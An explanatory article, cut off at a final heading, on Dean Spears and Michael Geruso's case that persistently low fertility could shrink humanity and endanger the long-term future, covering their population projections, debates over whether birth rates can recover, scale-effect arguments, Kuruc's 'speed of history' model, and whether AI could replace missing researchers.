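# Dean Spears on depopulation, longtermism and existential risk

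## What does Spears warn longtermists about?

Global depopulation is a fall in the world's population that continues generation after generation because people have too few children to replace themselves. Dean Spears, an economist and demographer at the University of Texas at Austin, and his colleague Michael Geruso argue that this is likely. They calculate that if birth rates worldwide settled at the level now normal in rich countries, the population would shrink within a few centuries to a small fraction of its present size.

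In *With a Whimper*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Geruso and Spears warn longtermists that the population could shrink for generations, until a shock that a larger humanity would have survived is enough to end humanity's prospects. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in the same volume, describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A common argument for it is that so many people could live in that future. Longtermists usually worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They usually picture a disaster, such as a pandemic, an asteroid, a supervolcano or a war lost to AI, rather than the slower route that Geruso and Spears describe.

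Spears holds a doctorate in economics from Princeton, according to Big Think's short profile, *Dean Spears*, and wrote an earlier book with Diane Coffey on sanitation, child development and caste in India. He is an associate professor at Austin and, according to Hear This Idea's *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, directs the university's Population Wellbeing Initiative. The initiative lists papers on topics ranging from infertility and Indian birth rates to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Geruso, an economist at the same university, advised on healthcare and population change at the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, according to Yascha Mounk, who interviewed them both.

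Spears' tie to Oxford is looser. The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page lists him as a senior research affiliate rather than staff. The institute, an Oxford center for philosophy, economics and psychology, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its account of its history lists *Essays on Longtermism* among its books and the book's three editors among its staff.

Geruso and Spears circulated the chapter as a working paper in 2023, and Oxford University Press published the volume, free to read online, in 2025. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) published the projections behind the chapter in *Long-term population projections*, in *PLOS One*. Spears and Geruso's book for general readers, *After the Spike*, came out on July 8, 2025, with an endorsement from Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is about existential risk. Karpf criticizes *After the Spike* in *Defusing the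 Depopulation Bomb* and remarks that its eighth chapter argues for longtermism without using the word. Most recently, Geruso and Spears (2026) concluded in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that low birth rates will probably last.

### Counting births

Demographers measure birth rates in two ways. The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have over her life if she had them at a given year's birth rate for each age. It is available every year, but it dips when women postpone having children, even if they have just as many later. Completed cohort fertility is the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. It determines whether a generation replaces itself, but nobody can know it until those women are in their forties.

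The replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the last, is slightly above two children per woman. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus one or two more to make up for children who die before becoming parents. Geruso and Spears use a figure of about 2.05. In *Making the Case for People*, a University of Texas at Austin interview about the book, Spears put the current world average at 2.3, down from around five in the 1950s, and said that two-thirds of people already live in countries below two. He calls for stabilization rather than growth, meaning a long-run average of about two children per two adults, which would hold the population steady at whatever size it had reached.

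### Five million figures or three

The best-known picture of how many people the future could hold comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he draws future people as stick figures, each standing for ten billion lives. He prints 954 of them over five pages and explains that the full drawing would need five million figures and some twenty thousand pages. The sum behind it is simple. Ten billion people alive at any one time, for 500 million years, makes 5 × 10^18 years of life. At 100 years a life, that is 5 × 10^16 lives, and dividing by ten billion gives five million figures. (The 2023 draft of the chapter once misprints the period as 500 billion years.)

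Geruso and Spears calculate that if the whole world settled at a total fertility rate of 1.66, the US rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion births would remain. About 120 billion people have already been born, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. By 2350, about 20 million babies would be born each year, compared with around 140 million in 2022. The world last had so few births in the ninth century.

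The gap between five million and three comes from different assumptions, not a disagreement about facts. MacAskill describes what could happen if humanity overcame every obstacle and kept its numbers up, and his drawing does not address who would bear and raise all those children. Geruso and Spears calculate what would follow from a given birth rate.

### How the projection works

Spears and colleagues use a cohort-component projection, a standard demographic method that follows people born in the same years as they age, have children and die. They start with the number of men and women in each five-year age group in each country. For each five-year step, they use death rates to calculate how many people survive into the next age group. They use women's birth rates by age to calculate the number of babies, then divide the babies into girls and boys. They can repeat this step to project the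 population any number of years ahead.

Up to 2100, the authors take birth and death rates from the United Nations' 2022 medium projection. They leave out migration, which changes the UN's world total for 2100 by only 12 million people. Beyond 2100, they pick one long-run total fertility rate (TFR) for the whole world and move every country toward it, raising or lowering its birth rates by 3 percent in each five-year step. That is cautious by recent standards, since the global TFR fell by roughly 7 percent between 2017 and 2022. They also assume that life expectancy rises to 100 years everywhere. Assuming 120 years instead gives much the same result, partly because most of the added years come after childbearing age.

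Spears and Geruso call the resulting graph the Spike. About five million people were alive 10,000 years ago, a billion in 1800 and more than eight billion today. The UN expects the population to peak in the 2080s, while two other forecasting groups expect a peak in the 2060s and 2070s. Annual births already peaked in 2014. If fertility then stays low, the population will fall about as fast as it rose. With a long-run TFR of 1.2, the world would have one billion people in 2340 and half a billion in 2380. The population would halve in those 40 years, compared with the 37 years it took to double in the middle of the twentieth century. The period with more than two billion people alive would last about 400 years. Only the part of the graph after 2100 is Spears and Geruso's own work. The historical part follows Our World in Data, a source that Spears, Vyas and colleagues had misreported and corrected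 in an erratum in July 2025.

The chapter's 2023 draft gives results for five long-run fertility rates. The last column of the table below shows how long births take to halve, which can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Long-run TFR | Where fertility was about this level in 2023 | Share of all births already past | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year | Years to halve |
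|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2495 | 2660 | 165 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2345 | 2445 | 100 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2275 | 2345 | 70 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2240 | 2280 | 40 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2235 | 2270 | 35 |

Ten million births a year is about 7 percent of the present number, and annual births were last that low around 800 BCE. Geruso and Spears acknowledge that this marker is arbitrary. They chose a fertility rate of 1.66 because it is familiar, not as a prediction, and the Literary Hub extract from *After the Spike* uses 1.6 instead. Countries with 38 percent of the world's people were already at or below 1.66 in 2023, so many of them would need more births to match the scenario.

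A hand calculation comes close to the model's results. With a TFR of 1.66 and replacement at 2.05, each generation is 1.66 ÷ 2.05 = 0.81 times the size of the one before. Births therefore halve in a little over three generations, or about a century at 30 years per generation, as in the table between 2345 and 2445. At 140 million births a year, the first generation has 4.2 billion births. Because each later generation shrinks by the same ratio, total births come to 4.2 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 22 billion. The model's figure is higher, at 26 billion, because fertility first follows the UN's more gradual decline instead of dropping to 1.66 at once.

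Geruso and Spears stress that the choice of fertility rate matters little at this scale, with two or three stick figures in every case. That is right for the lower rates, partly because of how they built the projection. All five scenarios share the same path to 2100, and at an average of, say, 120 million births a year, those decades alone would bring more than nine billion births. Fertility then changes by only 3 percent every five years, so it would take about a century to fall from the UN's 1.86 in 2100 to 1.0.

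Small differences in fertility matter more near replacement. At a fertility rate of 1.8, the table implies about 35 billion births still to come, and births stay above ten million a year until 2660, two centuries longer than at 1.66. "A few centuries" describes that scenario only loosely.

### If birth rates recover

All these numbers show what would happen if fertility settled at a given level and stayed there. Spears and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Demographers did not design the cohort-component method to describe a world of very few people, and Geruso and Spears see little chance that the arithmetic would hold "until the last couple has only one child". They extend the projection that far to show how quickly humanity could become small enough to be vulnerable.

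Earlier long-range projections varied widely with the assumed fertility rate. In 2004 the UN published a projection to 2300 in which the population leveled off at about nine billion. In 2013 Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov dropped the assumption that it would level off in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*. They projected 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 with a TFR of about 1.5, then the European level, and 33 to 37 billion with a TFR of 2.5.

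The 2024 paper includes a recovery in fertility, which no earlier projection of this kind had done, as far as its authors know. In these scenarios fertility first heads for a low level after 2100, then begins to rise to replacement in 2125, 2150 or 2175. The population eventually stops falling in every case, but its final size depends heavily on when the rise begins. It settles at about eight billion people if the rise begins in 2125, but at two to four billion if the rise begins in 2175 and fertility had been heading for a very low level until then.

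If fertility had been heading for 1.66, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 percent smaller, and a delay of 30 years makes it 19 percent smaller. This matches the hand calculation, in which one more generation at 1.66 multiplies the size of every later generation by 0.81. A return to replacement does not recover the lost numbers. For that, people would have to average more than 2.05 children for a time.

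A recovery at almost any size would also greatly change the comparison with MacAskill. If the world settled at two billion people, each living 100 years, and lasted for his 500 million years, it would contain 10^16 lives, or a million of his figures. The count of three therefore holds only if fertility never returns to replacement. Geruso and Spears say that their warning does not need that assumption. They are concerned about the next few centuries, when a shrinking population might lose the capacity for progress, or meet a disaster it could not survive, before any recovery came.

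## Will birth rates stay low for centuries?

The world's population will follow the Spike downward only if fertility stays below replacement for generations. In their 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Geruso and Spears argue that it probably will, relying mainly on the historical record. Where women's lifetime births have fallen well below two, later generations have not returned to replacement.

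### The record of lifetime births

Geruso and Spears judge that record by completed cohort fertility, because postponed births distort the yearly TFR. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age at which women give birth rises by a tenth of a year each year. Ten years then contain only nine years' worth of births, so the TFR drops to 1.8 even though every woman still has two children. It returns to 2.0 once the average age stops rising.

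The Human Fertility Database collects birth statistics from countries with reliable records. Cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 of these countries, and no later cohort in any of them has reached 2.1, according to passages of the article quoted in a blog post, *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026). The number of countries is 27 in the chapter's 2023 draft and 26 in Spears' 2025 interviews, with the same result.

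The cutoff of 1.9 leaves out the United States, which shows that fertility can recover from just below replacement. American women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average, and those born in 1978 had 2.20, according to Geruso and Spears' working paper *Childless or Child-fewer?* (2025). They call the country an outlier. Over the same period, cohort fertility fell in 17 of the 18 other countries with data and barely rose in the other, Denmark. The yearly US rate has since dropped to about 1.6.

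The record also covers only about one generation, since the draft's count starts with women born in 1950 and the database figures in the working paper end with women born in 1979. The countries are not independent tests either, because most are rich and probably share many of the causes of low fertility. The record is good evidence that a rebound is neither quick nor automatic, but much weaker evidence about birth rates ten generations from now.

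### Childlessness and smaller families

Public discussion of low birth rates often centers on people who have no children. To measure how much childlessness contributes to the decline, Geruso and Spears calculate cohort fertility as the share of women who become mothers multiplied by the average number of children per mother. They compare women born around 1956 with women born around 1976 in 19 countries. Cohort fertility fell from 2.01 to 1.77, as childlessness rose from 10 to 14 percent and the average number of children per mother fell from 2.23 to 2.06.

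Childlessness accounts for 0.09 births, or 38 percent of the decline (37 percent in the journal article). This is the change in the share of women who are mothers, 4.4 percentage points, multiplied by the average number of children per mother across both generations, about 2.15. Smaller families account for the rest. The split varies widely between countries. In Japan, where childlessness rose from 15 to 27 percent, it accounts for about two-thirds of the fall by the same formula. In India, Geruso and Spears compared 48 districts with cohort fertility below two with the 48 highest-fertility districts, and childlessness explained only 6 percent of the gap.

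In 12 of 31 countries, mothers have averaged fewer than 2.1 children. If every childless woman there had instead had as many children as the average mother, the next generation would still have been too small to replace the current one. Treating infertility or helping people find partners might raise births, but in those countries it could not bring birth rates back to replacement level unless mothers also had more children.

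### What governments have managed to change

Romania is the starkest case of a policy that changed yearly birth rates. In 1966 its dictatorship issued Decree 770, which severely restricted abortion and access to contraception. The total fertility rate nearly doubled the following year. But a woman who had an unplanned baby in 1968 could avoid a later pregnancy and end up with as many children as she would have had anyway. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), Geruso and Spears compare Romania with Bulgaria, a communist neighbor with similar yearly rates before and after the policy. While the decree was in force, Romanian women's lifetime births showed no large, lasting rise relative to Bulgarian women's.

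Stone (2026), in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, disputes this reading. He compares Romania with several neighbors and weights each cohort by how much of its fertile life fell under the decree. The most exposed women had more children than women of the same age in any of the comparison countries, and the difference shrank as exposure fell. Stone concedes that the timing does not match exactly. He also credits the larger family benefits that came with the decree, because fifth births rose 53 percent between 1966 and 1970 even though women could still legally abort a fifth pregnancy. He still regards the coercion as evil, citing forced examinations, deaths from botched abortions and a growing number of children in state care.

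If Stone is right, policy can change family size, at least while it lasts. Romania still wouldn't be an example of a lasting return to replacement, because the gain disappeared after the regime fell. In the other direction, Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues, whose study the blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* also covers, found that China's 1970s campaign for later marriage and fewer births cut the TFR by almost one child per woman. Most of the drop came from fewer lifetime births rather than delay. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Geruso and Spears' 2023 draft that coercive policies did terrible harm "without changing aggregate fertility rates".

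Generous support for parents has not returned birth rates to replacement level either. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland each spend about twice as large a share of their economies on family benefits as the United States does. In 2019 the TFR was 1.70 in Sweden and Denmark, 1.53 in Norway and 1.35 in Finland, compared with 1.70 in the United States. The comparison cannot show how low Nordic rates would have been without the spending. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* lists as unknown whether universal, generous support could close the gap between how many children people intend to have and how many they have.

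### A 90 percent chance

Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, statisticians at the University of Washington, estimated in 2023 that global fertility has a 90 percent chance of staying below replacement until 2300. Geruso and Spears report that the pair's median TFR for 2300 is 1.72, which is between the US and South American scenarios in the Spike projections. Karpf replies that he knows of no hundred-year forecast by an economist that has held up, and calls the exercise futurism. Most population scientists avoid projections that long because such projections are usually wrong, according to The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about population data*.

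Geruso and Spears defend demographers' record. The UN's 1968 projection of the population in 2000 was off by 4.6 percent, and its 1990 projection for 2025 by 3.6 percent. But they also explain that such forecasts do well because most of the people who will be alive in 30 years, and nearly all who will then be parents, have already been born. That advantage disappears long before 2300, when birth rates will depend on the choices of people whose great-grandparents have not yet been born. The 90 percent figure is a reasonable summary of what past birth rates suggest, but it cannot account for social changes that have no precedent in the data.

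Recent birth rates have at least been lower than expected, which fits Spears' view. The UN has revised its projections down substantially, and fertility has fallen further in many countries that were already below replacement a decade ago, according to *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026).

### Could births recover on their own?

Critics object that the projection extrapolates a few decades of low fertility over several centuries. Spears answers that the decline is much older than that. French fertility has been falling since the 1700s, and in Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025) he puts the world average at around six children per woman in 1800 and perhaps five and a half in 1900. This history is good evidence against blaming the decline on the pill or recent house prices, but it does not show how long fertility can stay below two, because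 for most of that time it was far above two. Quiggin (2025), in *If something can't go on forever, it will stop*, points out that child deaths fell so steeply that the number of surviving daughters per woman rose until the early 1960s. The long decline in fertility therefore coincided with a growing population, and nobody has observed how people behave when the whole world's population shrinks.

Geruso and Spears are most convincing when they argue that there is no reason to expect fertility to settle at two. A couple can choose to have two children, but nobody chooses the average for a population, and Geruso and Spears know of no force that pulls it toward replacement. In countries where fertility fell to two, it kept falling, and Japan has been below replacement for 50 years. Weil (2024) rejects the same assumption in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*. The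 argument removes a reason to expect fertility to recover to exactly two, but it also gives no reason to expect it to stay at 1.7.

In his review of *After the Spike*, Quiggin relies on deliberate action rather than an automatic mechanism to stop the decline. He invokes Stein's Law, which holds that if something cannot go on forever, it will stop, and expects drastic action if the population ever came close to the minimum for civilization. He cites a guess by the science fiction writer Charlie Stross that this minimum is 100 million, and thinks the world is nearly a thousand years from reaching it, so the matter can be left to distant descendants. His timetable assumes that the population halves once a century. In the projection with a long-run TFR of 1.2, the population halves faster and would fall below 100 million by about 2470 if it continued at that pace. Quiggin also agrees with Spears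 and Geruso that no known policy makes much difference to birth rates, so those descendants would have no obvious means of acting, and the decline could end, as Stein's Law requires, without a recovery.

Birth rates might instead rise because depopulation leaves houses empty. Karpf imagines the year 2175, with about four billion people living in a world built for ten billion, and finds it plausible that they would have slightly more children. *Downside of Fertility*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, lends this some support by reporting that rises in birth rates almost always follow an easing of economic constraints. Geruso and Spears respond to a simpler claim, that children have become unaffordable. They argue that living standards have risen while births have fallen, so families could buy what people bought in 1990, have as many children as people had then, and still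 have money left over. Quiggin adds that policies which make raising a family easier usually make the alternatives easier too. These points suggest that cheap housing alone would not raise birth rates enough, but they do not test Karpf's scenario, for which there is no data yet.

### High-fertility groups

If some groups keep having large families, they should in time outnumber everyone else. Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of the population and averages three children per woman, while everyone else averages 1.66. The group's size relative to the rest grows by a factor of about 1.8 (3 ÷ 1.66) each generation, so it becomes the majority in under eight generations, or roughly 230 years. This assumes that all its children stay and have equally large families. If fewer than about 68 percent do (the replacement rate of 2.05 ÷ 3), and nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks.

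In *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* (2022), Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, including Spears and Geruso, argued that high-fertility groups can sustain long-term population growth only if their fertility is high enough and children inherit it reliably enough, generation after generation. Spears' favorite counterexample to reliable inheritance is Geruso's family, who were French Catholics in Quebec. Geruso's grandmother grew up among perhaps nine siblings, while Geruso has one brother and one child. Geruso and Spears also divided India's population into 16 groups by religion, education and region, and found that fertility was falling in all of them.

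Geruso and Spears also cite Tom Vogl's estimate that differences in family size between groups raise the TFR by an average of 4 percent in populations where it is below three. That would lift 1.66 to only 1.73, but if the effect accumulated, adding another 4 percent each generation, fertility would reach replacement in five or six generations. Simulations by Warren (2015), which they also quote, suggest slower change, with a small high-fertility group needing about seven centuries to make a major difference worldwide.

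A biological version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex was enough to produce children. Now people who want children for their own sake leave more descendants, and if that desire is partly genetic, it should spread. When Pethokoukis raised the evolved drive to reproduce in an interview, Spears replied that humans, unlike other animals, have culture and make decisions. But inherited differences could influence those decisions. Arenberg and colleagues show that high-fertility families are not mathematically certain to take over the population. It remains unsettled how much inherited variation exists and whether it could matter within ten generations.

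### Artificial wombs and automated childcare

Technology could change how people decide whether to have children. An artificial womb would spare women pregnancy and birth but not the years of care that follow, so automated childcare might do more to make larger families attractive. Societies could even separate births from parents' decisions and raise some children communally. Geruso and Spears ask whether anyone should be confident that such changes will arrive within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has dwindled, though they do not argue that the changes are impossible. Their doubt is a fair reason to take the risk seriously but a weak reason to expect low fertility to last, because three centuries is ample time for inventions that would make today's birth rates a poor guide.

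### Research before policy

Spears has no policy to propose for returning birth rates to replacement level. "There's nothing shovel-ready here," he told Pethokoukis. He wants research, public discussion and more support for people who would like to be parents, and he does not tell anyone that their own decision about children is wrong. He takes climate science as his model. The UN expects the population to peak in about six decades, and about six decades ago Lyndon Johnson's White House recognized that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Spears says it would have been wrong to respond then by demanding an immediate end to the combustion engine. The research that followed helped to produce cheap alternatives.

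The comparison is weaker in one respect, because climate scientists in the 1960s knew what caused the warming, while Geruso and Spears write that nobody really knows why fertility is falling almost everywhere. Explanations based on women's careers do not fit south India, where fertility is below replacement even though only a minority of women do paid work. Karpf argues that the two problems also differ because past emissions make climate change harder to deal with, while too few births today do not stop later generations from choosing larger families. He is right about their choices, but waiting still matters because a later recovery leaves a smaller population.

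When Geruso and Spears described the chapter's ideas to a colleague in public health, she warned them that supporters of inequality and coercion would use depopulation to justify another round of repressive politics. They call her concern wise and write that she may be right, but say they do not know what will happen. They write that societies might also respond by investing in children, gender equality and the freedom to become a parent or not, though they concede that this hope may be naive. In The Atlantic's *Should You Be Having More Babies?*, Spears distinguishes himself from traditionalists who want to bring back rigid, unequal gender roles.

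Karpf finds that answer inadequate while pronatalists such as JD Vance hold power, and notes that Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2021 to support Geruso and Spears' research. Their best protection against misuse has been their argument that coercion does not work. If Stone and Babiarz are right that coercion can change how many children women have, the case against it has to rest on the harm it does.

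## How could a smaller population endanger the long-run future?

Geruso and Spears argue that humanity may need many people working over the next few centuries to reach a long and flourishing future. Their argument relies on scale effects, which are gains in average living standards that come from a larger population or economy. Without those gains, a shrinking world might progress more slowly and have less to spend on protecting itself.

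### Specialization, ideas and fixed costs

In a large economy, people can spend whole careers on narrow tasks, and together they can have more expertise because there are more of them. Geruso and Spears suppose that a much smaller economy could still make toasters, but they are less sure that it could develop something like the mRNA vaccines against COVID, since a world with far fewer people would have far fewer molecular biologists.

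People also produce ideas, which are non-rival, meaning that using them does not use them up. Spears gave the example of an antibiotic on Hear This Idea. A pill is gone once a child swallows it, but the formula is still there for the next child. Spears works with nurses in Uttar Pradesh who keep premature babies warm by "kangaroo mother care", a technique that doctors and nurses in Colombia refined because they had no incubators. A larger population would not use up such ideas, and it would find new ones sooner.

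The last scale effect comes from fixed costs, which are the same however many people share them. If a disease strikes one person in five million, a specialist clinic would have 2,000 possible patients in a world of ten billion people and two in a world of ten million. Bus routes and sewers also need enough users to be worth building. Geruso and Spears apply the idea to the carbon dioxide that will remain in the air after emissions reach net zero. The amount to remove will be the same whatever the size of the later population, and a larger economy could more easily afford to remove it, if its politicians chose to.

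### Why economic growth could end

The economist Charles Jones worked out what a falling population would do to progress in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In the theory Jones builds on, people produce ideas and ideas raise productivity. Kevin Kuruc, an economist at Spears' Population Wellbeing Initiative, uses a simplified version of it. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, writes:

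growth rate of A = θ × N × A^(−β)

Here A is productivity, N is the population, θ is the average person's contribution to research, and β is how much harder further gains become as knowledge accumulates. Adding up this growth over time gives:

A^β = A₀^β + βθ × (all the years that people have lived since the start)

The total in brackets rises forever if the population is steady, and productivity rises with it, but the total approaches a limit if the population shrinks at a constant rate. If a population of ten billion halved every century, it and its descendants would live about 1.44 trillion person-years in all, as many as a steady population of ten billion would live in 144 years. Productivity would level off at whatever that much effort could achieve, while the population shrank toward zero.

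In Jones' model, growth ends but people do not become poorer. Geruso and Spears note that reality could be worse, because the model leaves out the resources needed to preserve knowledge and keep it usable. They add that better information technology might make up for this.

### The asteroid tax

Geruso and Spears also apply the idea of fixed costs to extinction. They imagine a threat, such as an asteroid, that will kill everyone unless humanity pays a large sum to deflect it. The sum is the same whether it saves ten billion people or ten million. They assume that both populations are equally rich per person, which favors the smaller one if scale effects are real. A tax of 0.1 percent on ten billion people raises ten million average incomes, while a tax of 50 percent on ten million people raises five million. The smaller population would have to give up its whole income to match what the larger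 one raises with 0.1 percent.

The reasoning is sound, but the danger is large only if the population becomes very small. If the decline in the Spike projections continued at the same pace, the world would reach ten million people around 2600 with a long-run fertility rate of 1.2, and only after 3100 with a rate of 1.66. With a 1 percent tax, a world of one billion people could raise as much as the larger world.

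In a footnote, Geruso and Spears set aside threats whose likelihood depends on how many people are alive. This is a large omission, because people build weapons as well as rockets, and many of the disasters that longtermists fear are human-made.

### The speed of history

Kuruc's paper fills much of that gap. It begins with a remark by the economist Edmund Phelps, who wrote in 1968 that he would not want to halve the population of every past year, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that halving the population would, on average, only delay Mozart. It would also halve the number of people living in each year before him, so the same number of people would live without his music. The second equation above extends this to technology. In it, productivity depends on the total number of years people have lived, whatever the date. A larger population brings both discoveries and lives forward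 at the same rate, so the 130 billionth person has the same technology whether the population is large or small.

If that is right, a larger population only makes the same events happen sooner, and its value depends on how history ends. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, illustrates this with small numbers. In the example, a discovery that raises living standards comes after people have lived a combined 100,000 years. A population of 100 takes 1,000 years to reach that total, and a population of 500 takes 200 years. The table shows the total years of life each population has before extinction.

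| Cause of extinction | Population of 100 | Population of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid strikes in year 500 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| The discovery itself soon kills everyone | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The discovery lets one person in 100,000 kill everyone | About 200,000 | About 200,000 |

The larger population gains only in the asteroid case. In the other two it reaches the same end in a fifth of the time.

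One of Geruso and Spears' collaborators, who has been developing the argument with Loren Fryxell, gives a version with more realistic numbers. Suppose progress leads to a fatal technology once 200 billion people have lived. About 120 billion people have already been born, which leaves 80 billion. Those births would take about 570 years at 140 million a year, or about 1,140 years at half that rate. The same number of people live in both cases, and they live equally well on average.

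If the population instead declines forever, as on the path of the Spike, total births stop near 150 billion. Humanity dies out before it reaches the fatal technology, with 50 billion fewer lives than a steady population of either size would have had. If the decline stops and the population levels off, total births still reach 200 billion, but more slowly. The toy case therefore gives a strong reason to avoid permanent decline, but no reason to hurry the recovery.

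The exact balance between people and ideas holds only if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. Researchers living at the same time may duplicate each other's work, which would make a larger population slightly worse for each person. Collaboration has the opposite effect, and so does forgetting, because people who live soon after a discovery can use it before it is lost. Kuruc tries a case in which doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 68 percent. In that case, a larger population leaves each person with less knowledge if knowledge decays by 0.1 percent a year, but with more if it decays by 0.3 percent. He considers the current evidence too limited to tell these cases apart.

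### Risks per year and risks per life

Whether a larger population helps depends on whether a risk grows with the number of years or the number of lives. The risk of an asteroid strike depends on the number of years, so with a larger population, more people will live before one hits. The risk from a rare individual who wants to end the world depends on the number of lives, because a population twice as large will on average produce such a person in half the time.

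The yearly risk of extinction from natural causes looks small. Kuruc cites a 2023 forecasting tournament in which forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and subject experts put it at 6 percent. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes over that period at about 0.004 percent. If natural risk continued at the same yearly rate, it would come to roughly 0.03 percent over 570 years and 0.06 percent over 1,140, so halving the population in the toy case would add only about 0.03 percentage points of natural risk. The larger population in the asteroid example does have a real advantage, but it protects against a very unlikely danger.

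However, human-made risks can also depend on how much time passes. Once countries have nuclear weapons, each year brings some chance of war, and there is no obvious reason for that chance to halve if the population does. MacAskill worries that economic stagnation would prolong a period of high existential risk. If new discoveries make the world safer, for example through better nuclear deterrence or cheap carbon removal, a larger population gets through the dangerous period in fewer years. Kuruc finds that in this case a larger population means more lives and higher average living standards. His neutral result therefore requires human-made danger to grow in step with lives or discoveries.

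A smaller population could be better for the long-run future if having more people alive at once makes ecological collapse more likely. The expected total years of life equal the population divided by the yearly risk of extinction. A population of ten billion facing a risk of 1 in 10,000 each year has an expected total of 100 trillion years of life. For five billion people, the total would be 75 trillion if the risk were 1 in 15,000, but 125 trillion if it were 1 in 25,000. The smaller population has the higher expected total only if halving the number of people more than halves the risk, and Kuruc writes that little is known about this relationship.

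The same distinction helps to sort the scale effects. In *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, an earlier version of the paper, Kuruc (2024) notes that humanity has to invent a product only once, so having more people alive at the same time does not lower the cost of invention per person who ever lives. But new people have to learn each specialist trade about every 50 years, the length of a working life, and the more people are alive in that period, the less the training costs each of them. Kuruc's argument therefore weakens the case for larger populations based on specialization and recurring fixed costs, such as keeping a hospital open, less than it weakens the case based on ideas. Natural resources count against larger populations, because more people have to share what nature supplies each year.

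Kuruc's best single guess is that a larger population only speeds up history, but he concludes that larger populations probably raise the number of people who will ever live, because population matters in many of the other possible cases. In *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, Kuruc (2026) also sees much at stake if low fertility lasts. He argues that a larger population is better able to find and carry out solutions to environmental problems, and that an aging electorate will probably make it harder to build coalitions for long-term sustainability.

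### Could low fertility make people richer?

Some demographers doubt that a smaller population must lower living standards. Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, argue that moderately low fertility can raise living standards, because fewer workers share the available capital and each becomes more productive. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, an article for the advocacy group Population Connection, quotes their estimate that the best fertility rate for material well-being in rich countries is often around 1.5 or lower. IIASA, the research institute where Marois works and Lutz is an emeritus scholar, says that in their view persistently low fertility can be sustainable and "even economically desirable".

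Marois and Lutz also expect parents and governments to invest more in each child when there are fewer children. In projections for China, they compare fertility rates of 0.8 and 1.7. The lower rate leads to fewer dependents per working-age person until around 2050, because there are fewer children. After that, it leads to more as the population ages. But once they allow for better education and changes in employment, the burden on workers does not increase much up to 2070, even at the lower rate.

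This is a good answer to fears about pensions and labor shortages over the next few decades, but it has little bearing on the centuries that concern Geruso and Spears. The UN projects that world population will peak after 2070, and until that peak a shrinking country can use ideas from a world that is still growing. Also, even if income per person rises, the total available for shared needs such as deflecting an asteroid may not. With a fertility rate of 1.5, each generation is 27 percent smaller than the last, so output per person has to rise by 37 percent per generation, or about 1 percent a year, to keep total output steady. That is a modest rate as long as new ideas keep coming, but Jones' model raises the possibility that they will not.

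### Could AI replace the missing people?

When asked on the Hear This Idea podcast whether AI could do the research instead, Spears said it might complement human researchers rather than replace them. Waterwheels and spreadsheets made people more productive, and if AI does the same for researchers, each additional person becomes more valuable. He also doubted that AI would want the things people want. A sandwich shop still needs customers, even if its sandwiches become cheaper to make. He added that AI could make up for missing people in the moral sense only if it were good at enjoying life.

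Spears argued that AI could become very good at research without making human researchers redundant, though he did not claim to know whether it will complement them. The world population will probably not start to fall for decades, so his argument answers the objection only if people remain useful partners in research through the centuries of decline that follow, however capable AI becomes.

The economist Adair Turner, whom Nater also quotes, expects AI to strengthen productivity growth and describes a world in which most jobs can be automated.

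If machines could replace researchers too, the argument from non-rival ideas would lose most of its force, since a smaller population might no longer mean fewer discoveries. The argument from specialization would be somewhat weaker, because AI could hold expert knowledge that would otherwise require many people. The argument from fixed costs would weaken least, because a clinic for a rare disease would still need patients. The asteroid example is an exception, because even a small population might be able to afford the rockets if machines did most of the work.

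Research done by AI would also change Kuruc's calculation. If AI determined how fast discoveries were made, the arrival date of a fatal technology would no longer depend on how many people were alive. The technology would then pose a risk per year, as the asteroid does, and more people would live before it arrived if the population were larger. Kuruc concludes more generally that, where new technology is the threat, the case for a larger population is stronger the less discovery depends on the number of people.

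## How does the loss compare with human extinction?

Spears would count a much smaller humanity as a loss even if it were safe and rich and nobody alive were worse off. On Hear This Idea, he called "the goodness in good lives" his most important argument, ahead of what other people might invent or help to pay for. He reasons that most people are glad to be alive and that future people probably would be too. With fewer people, there are fewer hugs and nice cups of coffee to enjoy.

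In their chapter for longtermists, Geruso and Spears write that the argument ultimately motivates their projections, but they set it aside to concentrate on economics and survival. Their one conjecture is that if longtermists will not fight for the billions of people who could live in the next century or so, they are unlikely to persuade anyone to invest in the trillions who could live thousands of years from now. Geruso and Spears call this "squishy" and offer no proof.

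### The total view

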